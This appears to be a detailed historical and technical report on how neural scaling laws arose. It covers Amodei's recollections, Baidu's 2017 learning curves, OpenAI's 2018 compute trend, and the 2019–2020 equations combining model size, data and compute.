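Amodei has dated his conviction differently in different interviews. In Amodei and Midha (2023), *Improving AI*, the investor Anjney Midha asks what had made him so confident that the scaling laws would hold, and he answers that "the moment was actually GPT-2 in 2019". His team had given GPT-2 five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth sentence in English, which it translated terribly. Some people saw a bad translation program, but Amodei thought the model had picked up a task from five examples and would improve with size. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and a group at OpenAI were among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020.

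| Account | Date he gives | What he says happened |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, August 2023 | 2014 to 2017 | His view of scaling formed gradually |
| Amodei and Midha, September 2023 | 2019 | GPT-2 gave him confidence that the trends would continue |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, late 2024 | 2014 to 2017 | He became convinced that scaled-up models could do a very wide range of cognitive tasks |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2019 and 2020 | He and others at OpenAI recognised the scaling laws |
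| Patel, early 2026 | 2019 | He first saw "the scaling" and thought of it as "50/50" |

Some of the differences between Amodei's accounts come from the questions he was asked. Patel asked in 2023 how far back his views went, while Midha asked about OpenAI's published experiments. The "50/50" seems to be about how far scaling would lead, because Amodei then compares it with his present 90% confidence that AI will match what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Someone can be sure that larger models do better and still doubt that they will get that far.

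This doesn't remove the conflict entirely. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he says he had real conviction about very general abilities by 2017, but in 2026 he says he wasn't sure in 2019. The later account is more believable on this point, because people who turn out to be right tend to remember having been more certain than they were. He probably had a strong hunch from Baidu onwards and became more confident with each new result.

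The hunch may have decided which experiments OpenAI ran, but it could not have supplied the exponents, which someone had to measure.

### What the physicists brought

The 2020 paper describes who did what. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research. Tom Henighan ran the LSTM experiments. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford developed the fast Transformer code that the experiments depended on. Jeff Wu, Benjamin Chess and Radford built the text datasets. Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project".

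Two theoretical physicists with no Baidu background led the work, and the two authors with a Baidu background contributed guidance and code. Guidance can include choosing the research question, and a single line isn't enough to establish how much Amodei's guidance shaped the paper.

Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University and had long been sceptical of AI. In the conversation Anthropic recorded, he says he had got bored with physics and wanted to work with his friends. Another founder, evidently Amodei, recalls that he never made an explicit pitch but kept showing Kaplan results from AI models, to make the point that they were very general, until Kaplan agreed.

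In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to young company founders, Kaplan (2025) says the scaling laws came from asking "the dumbest possible question". Everyone in the 2010s said big data was important, so he wanted to know how big the data should be and how much it helped. People had also noticed that larger models did better, and he asked how much better. He remembers that when brilliant AI researchers told him learning converges exponentially, he asked whether they were sure it wasn't a power law.

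Whether error falls exponentially or as a power law makes a large difference to a forecast. Suppose that going from one million examples to two million halves the avoidable error. If the decline is exponential, every further million halves it again, and at ten million examples only about 0.2% of the avoidable error at one million is left. If it is a power law, the error halves only when the data doubles, and 10% is left at ten million. More data would soon be of little use under an exponential, but under a power law it keeps helping, though each halving takes twice as much additional data as the one before.

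Researchers at Baidu had found that performance improves with more data according to a power law before Kaplan took up the question. Kaplan doesn't mention this in his talk, though the 2020 paper cites the Baidu study. He also says that the trends were as precise as anything in physics or astronomy, which overstates their precision, since the paper's two estimates of the data exponent differ by 8%.

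Kaplan says physics gave him the habit of looking for the largest trends and making them as precise as possible. He did not apply quantum field theory to AI, but he found it fairly useful to study approximations in which a network's matrices are very large. In the 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues compare their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. They hoped for an underlying theory that would explain the scaling laws, as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics.

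Kaplan and McCandlish measured the exponents first and left the theory for later, much as the Baidu team had done and unlike the theorists of the early 1990s.

McCandlish has said less in public about this period. According to a career profile, The Org's *Sam McCandlish*, McCandlish has a Stanford doctorate in theoretical physics, with research on quantum gravity, and built a team at OpenAI to study the science and scaling of machine learning. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei had already worked together on a 2018 paper about the critical batch size, and the 2020 paper relies on it for both its compute figures and its rule for dividing a compute budget. This is the clearest case of a later result building on an earlier one, and it happened inside OpenAI. The 2018 paper also shows that Kaplan had been working on AI for slightly longer than the "about six years" he gave in June 2025.

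The two laboratories had different reasons for studying scaling. At Baidu, Hestness and colleagues wanted to estimate how much data and compute better accuracy would require, and which investments would most improve products. At OpenAI, according to the founders' conversation, the scaling work belonged to a safety team that Amodei had started. The team thought forecasting AI progress would help persuade people to take both the team and the risks seriously.

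### Other people who left Baidu

Author lists connect several more people from Baidu with later work on large models.

| Person | At Baidu | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rewon Child | Speech-recognition papers in 2017 | OpenAI's paper of January 2020 |
| Heewoo Jun | The 2017 study | OpenAI's follow-up of October 2020 |
| Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou | The 2017 study | Google's paper on its T5 language model, 2019 |
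| Erich Elsen | *Deep Speech 2* | DeepMind's Chinchilla study, 2022 |
| Joel Hestness | First author of the 2017 study | Cerebras, a maker of AI chips |
| Greg Diamos | *Deep Speech 2* and the 2017 study | MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf speed tests for AI hardware, and the AI company Lamini |

None of the nine people who wrote the 2017 study co-wrote OpenAI's January 2020 paper or appears in its acknowledgements, which thank Sutskever and ten others for discussions and comments on drafts. Jun is the closest link, because he worked on the Baidu study and then on scaling laws at OpenAI. But among OpenAI's scaling-law papers, his name appears only on the October follow-up, nine months after the main result became public. Child co-wrote the January paper, but he came from Baidu's speech work and contributed code.

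Former colleagues may also have talked to each other, and anyone at OpenAI could read Baidu's published papers. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, appears to have read Baidu's early speech papers while he was a journalist, before he joined OpenAI in 2016. In the founders' conversation, a speaker who is evidently Clark remembers printing out Amodei's Baidu papers to read at home and thinking that "something completely crazy" was happening.

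Similar habits at the two laboratories are weaker evidence. Kaplan says he mostly uses scaling laws to check whether a training run is broken, a use Hestness and colleagues had recommended in 2017. He could have got the idea from them, but anyone with a reliable trend line would probably treat a point that misses it as a sign of a fault, even without that advice.

Some people who had worked together at Baidu later reached different conclusions. Elsen and Amodei both co-wrote *Deep Speech 2*. In 2022 Elsen co-wrote the Chinchilla study, which overturned the rule for dividing a compute budget that OpenAI had published in 2020 in a paper Amodei guided.

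## How training compute became an axis

Baidu's learning curves plot error against the amount of training data. OpenAI's 2020 paper also plots error against training compute, which is closer to what a laboratory pays for. Before then, OpenAI had counted the operations used to train well-known AI systems, but had not compared how well the systems performed. Baidu had projected how much compute its accuracy targets would require without plotting error against compute.

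### OpenAI's count of 2018

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018). They thought data, better algorithms and compute drove AI progress, and they chose compute because it was by far the easiest to measure. They counted the operations used to train a single model rather than the capacity of a whole data centre. They thought this count was "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are".

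A system qualified if it was fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for its time and had enough published detail for an estimate. These criteria suit a study of the largest training runs, but applying them takes a lot of judgement. The chart has 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. They include Baidu's Deep Speech 2, so Amodei was measuring a system he had helped build.

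Amodei and Hernandez had two ways to estimate compute. When they knew the network's design, they counted:

$$\text{operations} = \text{multiply-adds per example} \times 2 \times 3 \times \text{examples} \times \text{passes}$$

The factor of 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as separate operations. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much computation. AlexNet needs 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image in the forward pass and went through 1.2 million images 90 times during training. OpenAI put the total at 0.0054 PF-days.

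When they didn't know enough about the design, they worked from the hardware. They multiplied the number of processors by their peak speed, the days of training and the share of peak speed that the processors were likely to reach, usually a third for GPUs. AlexNet ran for five to six days on two GPUs, which gives 0.0058 PF-days. Five of the published examples use both methods:

| System | Task | Operations counted (PF-days) | Estimated from hardware (PF-days) |
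|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image classification | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image classification | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Automatic network design | 22 | 31 |

The two estimates never differ by more than a factor of about 1.4. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is enough for a trend this steep. Compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, and the best-fitting line doubled every 3.4 months. Under Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, compute would have grown sevenfold. (The post first gave 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, and early commentators used that figure.) Faster chips explain part of the growth, but most of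 it came from researchers paying to run more chips in parallel.

The PF-day made these systems comparable. OpenAI likened it to the kilowatt-hour, since both multiply a rate by a length of time. It counts only operations actually performed, whatever their numerical precision, so the time a chip sits idle adds nothing.

The 2018 chart plots compute on the vertical axis and date on the horizontal. It doesn't show performance, which would have been hard to plot because a Go program and a speech recogniser have no score in common. OpenAI remarked that within many fields "more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance", but gave no measurements. It also listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the original Transformer of 2017, which used 0.089 PF-days, slightly less than the image classifier VGG from three years earlier.

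### What critics made of the trend

Two months later, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford such growth. Compute per experiment was rising tenfold in just under a year, while the price of a given amount of compute took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost roughly $10 million. At that pace, the largest experiment would in 3.5 to 4.5 years cost $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google. In five or six years, it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP. Specialised chips that made compute 1,000 times cheaper would extend the trend by another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

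By the same arithmetic, if the trend held for 3.5 years, the largest experiment would pass 7 million PF-days, the median estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. That milestone is very uncertain, because the estimates Carey used range from 200 to $7 \times 10^{13}$ PF-days.

Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, objected to reading the trend as a sign that very capable AI was near. Garfinkel argued that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had also overestimated how much progress each unit of compute produced and how long the growth could last. In drug research, exponentially rising spending with steady results is a cause for concern, and Garfinkel held that anyone who wanted to treat AI differently should explain why.

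As this objection shows, the 2018 chart lacked a measure of performance, so nobody could work out the return on compute. The 2020 paper supplied one for language models. With its exponent of 0.050, a 300,000-fold increase in compute, equal to the rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, would multiply a language model's loss by 0.53. If compute grows tenfold a year, the loss falls by about 11% a year. Those returns look as poor as Garfinkel feared, but loss is only a stand-in for usefulness. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide seemingly sudden changes in what a model can do.

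Growth did slow down. In the newest estimate, *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Total growth over that period is about 10,000-fold. At the estimated rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months instead of every 3.4.

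Some of the difference comes from which systems are included. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Even without them, Epoch AI found that growth among the ten largest models at any time slowed around 2018, to roughly fourfold a year. This may be because early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, and going much further required large dedicated clusters.

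As of mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4's, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or 5.8 million PF-days. This was still just short of the milestone that the 2018 trend would have passed by about the end of 2021.

### What Baidu worked out about compute

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu treated compute mainly as a hardware question. They wrote of a "close tie" between hardware speed and model accuracy. Since error falls predictably with more data, and the model size needed to fit the data grows predictably too, each faster generation of chips should bring a predictable gain in accuracy. Fields with steeper curves would gain more, so chip designers could use the curves to decide where to concentrate. Developers who trade some accuracy for speed, for example by using low-precision arithmetic, may recover it if the extra speed lets them train a larger model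 on more data.

The 2017 study proposes using the curves to project compute requirements but doesn't do so. In 2019 Hestness and colleagues projected these requirements for five tasks. They chose a target error for each task, partly by asking experts. They used the data curve to find how many examples the target would require, then the model-size curve to find how many parameters. Finally, they measured how many operations each network performs per example and found that, above 30 to 100 million parameters, this number grows almost in proportion to the parameter count.

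For word models, the target was to reduce the loss from 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word. With an exponent of 0.066, that takes about 100 times as much data, and a dataset that size needs a model 23 times as large. The table gives the projections for all five tasks. The compute column, which isn't in the paper, is the product of the two columns before it.

| Task | Error, current to target | Data | Model size | Compute for one pass | Time for one pass on one chip |
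|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word models | 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word | × 100 | × 23 | × 2,300 | 84 years |
| Character models | 1.30 to 0.70 bits per character | × 971 | × 456 | × 440,000 | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% to 12% | × 750 | × 90 | × 68,000 | 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% to 4% | × 33 | × 6.6 | × 220 | 93 days |
| Image classification | 19.4% to 5% | × 81 | × 12 | × 970 | 84 days |

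The times assume a chip similar to Nvidia's V100 with unlimited memory. Hestness and colleagues worked out a plan to shorten the word model's 84 years. They first switched to a network design that needed less computation, which cut the time by a factor of nearly 12, and then spread the work over 2,048 chips. One pass through the data would then take about a week, though the chips would do useful arithmetic at only 14.5% of their peak rate. The researchers mainly recommended chips with much more memory.

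The language projections are probably too low for these networks. Hestness and colleagues set both language targets close to Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates of the lowest possible error for English. The curve should flatten near that limit, but they extended a pure power law right up to it.

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu knew OpenAI's compute analysis by this time and cited it as a characterisation of growth in compute based on "coarse approximations". Their own method was finer, but they still asked how much compute a given accuracy would require. They chose the model size to suit the data and then calculated the compute needed, rather than fixing the amount of compute and looking for the best model it could train.

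### Six operations per parameter per token

To plot loss against compute, Kaplan and colleagues needed a simple way to calculate the compute of any training run. Most of the arithmetic in a Transformer is multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so the forward pass of a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token.

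The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size for every matrix. One finds how the loss depends on the parameters in that matrix, so that training can adjust them. The other finds how the loss depends on the matrix's inputs, which the network needs to continue back to the earlier layers. Each costs $2N$, so the backward pass costs $4N$. For a single pass through $D$ tokens, the total is

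$$C \approx (2N + 4N) \times D = 6ND$$

Take a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest in the 2020 study, and 23 billion tokens, the size of WebText2:

$$6 \times (1.5 \times 10^{9}) \times (23 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

Dividing by $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ gives 2.4 PF-days. That is about 400 times AlexNet's training compute, but less than 1/700 of the 1,860 PF-days Carey gives for AlphaGo Zero. Training this model for OpenAI's standard run of about six passes would take 13.6 PF-days.

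The rule leaves out some of the work a Transformer does when it relates each token to earlier ones. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the omitted work as a share of the $6N$ is the length of the text the model takes in (1,024 tokens in most of the runs) divided by 12 times the network's width. The share is 5% for a network 1,600 wide and 67% for one of their smallest, 128 wide. The rule therefore understates the compute of narrow models, though an error of that size matters little on a plot that spans eight orders of magnitude.

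The factor of six had already appeared as $2 \times 3$ in OpenAI's 2018 formula. In its estimate for Deep Speech 2, OpenAI counted one multiply-add per parameter for each step of audio, which amounts to $6ND$ with audio steps in place of tokens. Baidu's measurements agree. Hestness and colleagues found 481 operations per parameter for each example in word models and 900 in character models. The examples were 80 words and 150 characters long, so both figures work out at about six per word or character. They also explained why the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, a ratio the 2020 paper assumes without explanation.

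### How to read L(C) off the training curves

The 2020 compute curve comes from many training runs plotted together. When the model and batch size are fixed, every step of a run uses the same amount of compute, so Kaplan and colleagues could convert the step number into compute with $C = 6NBS$ and plot the loss against it. Each run gives a falling curve. A small model uses little compute per step, so its loss starts to fall at low compute, but it levels off early. A large model's curve begins further to the right and ends lower.

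Suppose the budget is one PF-day. At OpenAI's usual batch size, a model with 200 million parameters has reached about step 137,000 by then, and a model with a billion parameters about step 27,000. Whichever model of any size has the lowest loss at that point sets the value of $L(C)$. Repeating this for every budget traces the lower edge of the whole bundle of curves, which the 2020 paper draws as a heavy black line. The fit to it is

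$$L(C) = \left(\frac{1.6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{PF-days}}{C}\right)^{0.057}$$

or 2.57 nats at one PF-day. After correcting for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues got the exponent of 0.050 that they recommend for predictions.

The translation curve that Hestness and colleagues built at Baidu is also a lower edge, since it uses the best network for each amount of data. Compute is a more practical axis because a single training run gave OpenAI points at many budgets, while each point on Baidu's curve required finished training runs on that amount of data. This helps explain how the compute trend could cover eight orders of magnitude when the data trend covers little more than two.

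It also has a drawback, which is that most points on the edge come from runs that were far from finished. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues normally reduced it gradually to zero over 250,000 steps. A run planned to finish at step 27,000 would have reduced it much sooner and might have reached a lower loss for the same compute.

The edge also depends on which models are in the collection. A bump at about $10^{-5}$ PF-days occurs where two-layer networks start to outperform one-layer networks, and Kaplan and colleagues left the one-layer networks out of the corrected fit.

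### The compute exponent implied by Baidu's results

Baidu never published an exponent for compute, but its word-model results contain nearly everything needed to derive one. The following calculation is this report's own. In the 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, loss falls as $D^{-0.066}$ and the best model size grows as $D^{0.69}$. If every run makes the same number of passes over its data, compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so

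$$C \propto D^{0.69} \times D = D^{1.69} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L \propto D^{-0.066} \propto C^{-0.066/1.69} \approx C^{-0.039}$$

OpenAI's exponent is 0.050. Ten times the compute lowers loss by about 9% on Baidu's figures and 11% on OpenAI's. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute with OpenAI's exponent and about 50 million times with Baidu's.

The result depends on several assumptions:

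- **The number of passes stays constant.** Hestness and colleagues don't report it. For the exponent to reach 0.050, the largest shard would have to need about nine times fewer passes than the smallest.
- **Operations grow in proportion to parameters.** In small word models, much of the size is in the embedding table, which costs almost no arithmetic to use. Allowing for this would lower the exponent to 0.037 at the least.
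- **Only the winning run counts.** The calculation ignores the cost of Baidu's search for the best model on each shard.
- **The best model for the data is also a good use of compute.** Baidu chose the model with the lowest loss, whatever it cost to train. A smaller model or a shorter run might have come close for much less.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, and OpenAI's 2020 fits provide a check. In them, loss falls as $N^{-0.076}$ with model size and $D^{-0.095}$ with dataset size. Suppose a laboratory increases both so that neither limits the gains from the other and, as in the Baidu calculation, keeps the number of passes over the data constant. Model size then grows as $D^{0.095/0.076}$, or $D^{1.25}$. Compute grows as the product of model size and dataset size, or $D^{2.25}$, so the compute exponent is $0.095/2.25$, or 0.042.

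| Results | Data exponent | Growth of model size with data | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, words | 0.066 | 0.69 | 0.039 |
| Baidu, characters, trained with stochastic gradient descent | 0.094 | 0.78 | 0.053 |
| Baidu, characters, trained with Adam | 0.095 | 0.92 | 0.050 |
| OpenAI, by the same method | 0.095 | 1.25 | 0.042 |
| OpenAI, from the lower edge with the batch-size correction | – | – | 0.050 |

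Calculated by the same method, OpenAI's exponent of 0.042 is close to Baidu's 0.039 for words. Most of the gap between 0.039 and 0.050 may therefore come from how the two laboratories allocated compute, rather than from their networks or text. On OpenAI's lower edge, the best runs stop well before convergence, and the amount of text they process grows much more slowly than the size of the model.

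The agreement is partly luck, though. Baidu's word models gain less from extra data than OpenAI's Transformers do, but their best model size also grows more slowly as data increases, so using more data requires less additional compute, and the two differences nearly cancel. The character models trained with Adam match OpenAI's exponent of 0.050 exactly, but they predict a much smaller unit of text. Baidu's word results cover only about a 25,000-fold range of compute under these assumptions, so a small bend in either of its curves would shift the exponent noticeably.

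## Model size and data in a single equation

The compute exponent implied by Baidu's results depended on how quickly the best model size grows with the dataset. Hestness and colleagues measured that growth in 2017 but never combined model size and data in one formula. Rosenfeld and colleagues did so in September 2019, and Kaplan and colleagues followed in January 2020 with a different equation. The formula most researchers use today is closer to Rosenfeld's.

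### Baidu's best model for each dataset

Based on theory, Hestness and colleagues expected the number of parameters needed to fit a dataset of size $D$ to grow as $D^{\beta_p}$, with $\beta_p$ somewhere between 0.5 and 1. From Banko and Brill's 2001 results, they estimated an exponent of about 0.72 for two of the older learning methods.

Their search for the best network on each shard of data gave them a second curve, the size of the winning network plotted against the amount of data. For word models, both the two-layer LSTMs and the recurrent highway networks followed

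$$N \propto D^{0.69}$$

with an uncertainty of about 5% in the exponent. The largest shard held 400 times as much text as the smallest, so the best model grew about 62-fold over that range.

A dataset has a best model size only if a network can be too large for it. The Baidu team had removed weight decay and used no dropout on the word models, so an oversized network could memorise its training text. Larger networks were also harder to train well, which may have led the team to underestimate the best sizes.

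This curve depends more on the details of training than the learning curve does. Four-layer LSTMs had a size exponent of 0.78 instead of 0.69, and image classifiers had one of 0.57. Switching character models from stochastic gradient descent to Adam raised the size exponent from 0.78 to 0.92 and made the best models roughly 8 to 11 times larger, but it hardly changed the data exponent.

Hestness and colleagues had fitted a power law plus a constant, $\gamma$, separately to each network of fixed size. Their fits didn't relate $\gamma$ to the number of parameters, $N$, so the fits for translation networks with 17 million and 48 million parameters couldn't predict the error of one with 30 million.

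### A sum of three terms

Rosenfeld and colleagues supplied the connection. They observed that on a fixed dataset, error falls as a power of model size and then levels off at a height that depends on the dataset. For a fixed model, error behaves the same way as the data grows. A simple equation with both properties is a sum:

$$\tilde{L}(N,D) = \frac{a}{D^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{N^{\beta}} + c$$

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to limited model size, and $c$ is the error that remains when both are unlimited.

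The sum has a flaw at the small end, where it grows without limit as $N$ or $D$ approaches zero. A real model with no data simply guesses. The team therefore put the sum inside a second function:

$$L = L_0\,\frac{\tilde{L}}{\sqrt{\tilde{L}^2+\eta^2}}$$

Here $L_0$ is the error of random guessing, and $\eta$ controls where the curve starts to fall below that level. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose this function for convenience and had no theory to justify it.

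They tested the equation on six image datasets and three text datasets. For each one, they halved the data five or six times and repeatedly cut the model to a quarter of its size, mostly by making it narrower. This gave 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size per dataset. Unlike the Baidu team, they kept learning rates and other settings fixed, so that results from small models would completely specify the large ones. Their largest language experiment used 100 million words and a Transformer with 41 million parameters, both far below OpenAI's 23 billion tokens and 1.5 billion parameters.

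The equation has five or six free parameters. When Rosenfeld and colleagues predicted combinations of model and data size they had left out of the fit, the average error was below 1% on every dataset, with a standard deviation below 5%. In another test, they fitted the equation only to models up to a sixteenth of full size, trained on up to an eighth of the data, and predicted the results for everything larger. Those predictions were off by an average of 4.5% for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 0.5% for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The method failed when the small models had barely improved on guessing, because their errors carried almost no information about the slope.

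With the fitted values for ImageNet, the error levels off at about 19%, but in projections from the same year Baidu set a target of 5% for image classification. The constant $c$ therefore probably describes the limit of one network design trained with fixed settings, and the limit of the task itself may be much lower.

### OpenAI's L(N,D)

Kaplan and colleagues combined their separate fits for size and data into

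$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

They based it on three principles:

1. A change of vocabulary should multiply every loss by the same factor. Adjusting $N_c$ and $D_c$ achieves this.
2. With unlimited data the equation should reduce to $L(N)$, and with unlimited model size it should reduce to $L(D)$.
3. When $D$ is very large, the extra loss from having finite data should shrink in proportion to $1/D$, with any corrections in whole-number powers of $1/D$.

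The third principle explains why $N$ has an exponent inside the bracket and $D$ doesn't. The argument is that overfitting comes from random variation in the training sample, and the variance of an average over $D$ examples falls as $1/D$. Kaplan and colleagues called the principle speculative and said they wouldn't be very confident in it without empirical support.

The fit to all their runs gave $\alpha_N = 0.076$, $\alpha_D = 0.103$, $N_c = 6.4 \times 10^{13}$ and $D_c = 1.8 \times 10^{13}$. This $D_c$ is a third of the value from the data curve alone, but the higher $\alpha_D$ nearly compensates, and the two versions of $L(D)$ differ by less than 3% at a billion tokens.

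Putting these values into the equation shows how size and data interact. The losses below are in nats per token:

| Model size | 100 million tokens | 1 billion | 22 billion | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 3.52 | 3.00 | 2.85 | 2.84 |
| 700 million parameters | 3.49 | 2.81 | 2.42 | 2.38 |

Making the model ten times larger lowers the loss by only 0.04 nats with 100 million tokens, but by 0.42 nats with 22 billion. In a plain sum like $\tilde{L}$, the larger model would lower the loss by the same amount in every column.

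Kaplan and colleagues described the fit as excellent except on the smallest subset of the data, and warned that better ways to reduce overfitting could change the results. The equation is therefore least reliable where data is scarcest and overfitting matters most.

To find out how much data a model needs, they compared its loss on a finite dataset with its loss on unlimited data. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by about 0.02, so they treated an excess of that size as negligible. Allowing an excess of 2% in the equation and solving for $D$ gives roughly

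$$D \gtrsim 5000 \times N^{0.74}$$

A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens by this rule, almost exactly the size of WebText2.

### Do Baidu and OpenAI disagree?

In the related-work discussion of their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that Baidu had found "super-linear scaling" of dataset size with model size, while they found "a sub-linear scaling". This is arithmetically correct. Inverting Baidu's relation for word models gives $D \propto N^{1/0.69}$, or $N^{1.45}$, so a model ten times larger goes with 28 times the data (24 to 34 times, given the 5% uncertainty). For the same increase in model size, OpenAI's rule gives 5.5 times the data.

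Hestness and colleagues at Baidu took a dataset and searched for the model with the lowest validation loss, whereas Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI took a model and worked out how much data would keep overfitting small. OpenAI's equation can't reproduce Baidu's search, because at any fixed $D$ the predicted loss keeps falling as $N$ grows, which would make the best model for every dataset infinitely large.

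Rosenfeld and colleagues used their 2019 equation to work out when more data stops helping a model of limited size. This happens when the data term is small compared with the size term, and the amount of data needed to reach that point grows with model size $N$ as $N^{\beta/\alpha}$. Their fitted exponents for WikiText-103, $\alpha = 0.74$ and $\beta = 0.56$, give $N^{0.76}$.

| Results | How the researchers matched data to models | Data as a power of $N$ | Data for a model ten times larger |
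|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, words | Best model for the data | 1.45 | × 28 |
| Baidu, characters, trained with stochastic gradient descent | Best model for the data | 1.28 | × 19 |
| Baidu, characters, trained with Adam | Best model for the data | 1.09 | × 12 |
| Baidu, images | Best model for the data | 1.75 | × 56 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, WikiText-103 | Enough data for the model | 0.76 | × 5.7 |
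| Rosenfeld and colleagues, ImageNet | Enough data for the model | 0.81 | × 6.5 |
| OpenAI | Enough data for the model | 0.74 | × 5.5 |

Useful data grows more slowly than model size on eight of the nine datasets that Rosenfeld and colleagues studied, as it did at OpenAI. The results in the table divide according to the method used to match data to models, so OpenAI's use of text or Transformers is unlikely to explain the whole contrast with Baidu.

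A more recent formula shows how both relations could hold at once. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, describe a model's shortfall as a sum of three parts:

$$h = p\,N^{-\alpha} + q\,T^{-\beta} + r\,N^{\gamma}D^{-\delta}$$

The first part is due to too few parameters and the second to too little training, where $T$ is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. The third is overfitting, which increases with model size and decreases with more distinct data. The loss increases with $h$.

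Suppose training is long enough for the second part to vanish. Kaplan and colleagues came close to holding the third part, overfitting, constant, which requires $D \propto N^{\gamma/\delta}$. The Baidu team found the best $N$ for each $D$, which means balancing the first part against the third and gives $D \propto N^{(\alpha+\gamma)/\delta}$. The second exponent is always larger, because the error from limited capacity shrinks as models grow and overfitting has to shrink with it. For the same set of models, the data needed could therefore grow sub-linearly with model size by OpenAI's method and super-linearly by Baidu's. Nobody has fitted this formula to the original Baidu runs, so it shows only that the two findings are compatible.

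A smaller disagreement remains over whether an oversized model does worse or just stops improving. Kaplan and colleagues expected no harm from extra size, given dropout and early stopping. Rosenfeld and colleagues mostly saw error level off, but on one image dataset it rose slightly for the largest models. The answer probably depends on how much researchers do to prevent overfitting.

Neither relation gives the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and data, which is a separate problem.

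### The missing constant

In 2017 Hestness and colleagues confirmed on toy problems that learning curves flatten at an irreducible error, but they never reached that point on real data, so their main learning curves are power laws with no constant term. Rosenfeld and colleagues required a constant for the irreducible error. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, although they knew that natural language has non-zero entropy, so no model can predict it perfectly.

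The design principles behind the equation in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" didn't require leaving out a constant term, since a change of vocabulary could rescale the constant along with everything else. But the paper's curves showed no bend, which left little basis for estimating one.

Later in 2020 OpenAI put the constant back for other kinds of data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained Transformers on images, video, paired images and text, and mathematics problems. They fitted

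$$L(x) = L_{\infty} + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha_x}$$

where $x$ is model size, compute or, in a few cases, dataset size. They called $L_\infty$ the irreducible loss and the second term the reducible loss. The split comes from information theory. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data plus a quantity called the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero for a perfect model.

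Images of 8 × 8 pixels show why the constant matters. The fit for model size is

$$L(N) = 3.12 + \left(\frac{N}{80}\right)^{-0.24}$$

in nats per token. Going from a million parameters to a billion lowers the total loss by less than 3%, from 3.22 to 3.14. A pure power law fitted to those totals would suggest that size hardly matters. The reducible part falls by 81%, however, from 0.104 to 0.020, which leaves about 4 nats for a whole image of 192 tokens. The last bits of loss can also be valuable. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify photographs, larger models kept getting better at it even after their loss on generating images had almost stopped falling.

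"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" is cautious about equating $L_\infty$ with entropy, because this requires that an infinitely large Transformer could learn the data perfectly. Two of its results give mixed support for doing so. For 16 × 16 images, the fits against data and compute give nearly the same constant, 2,013 and 2,023 nats per image. In mathematics, where the question fully determines the answer, the entropy should be zero, but the fits on harder test problems give 0.28 for model size and 0.14 for compute.

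Henighan and colleagues could not estimate the entropy of text, even with results from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters. Their fits for language were therefore still pure power laws with no constant term, and the exponent for model size was 0.070.

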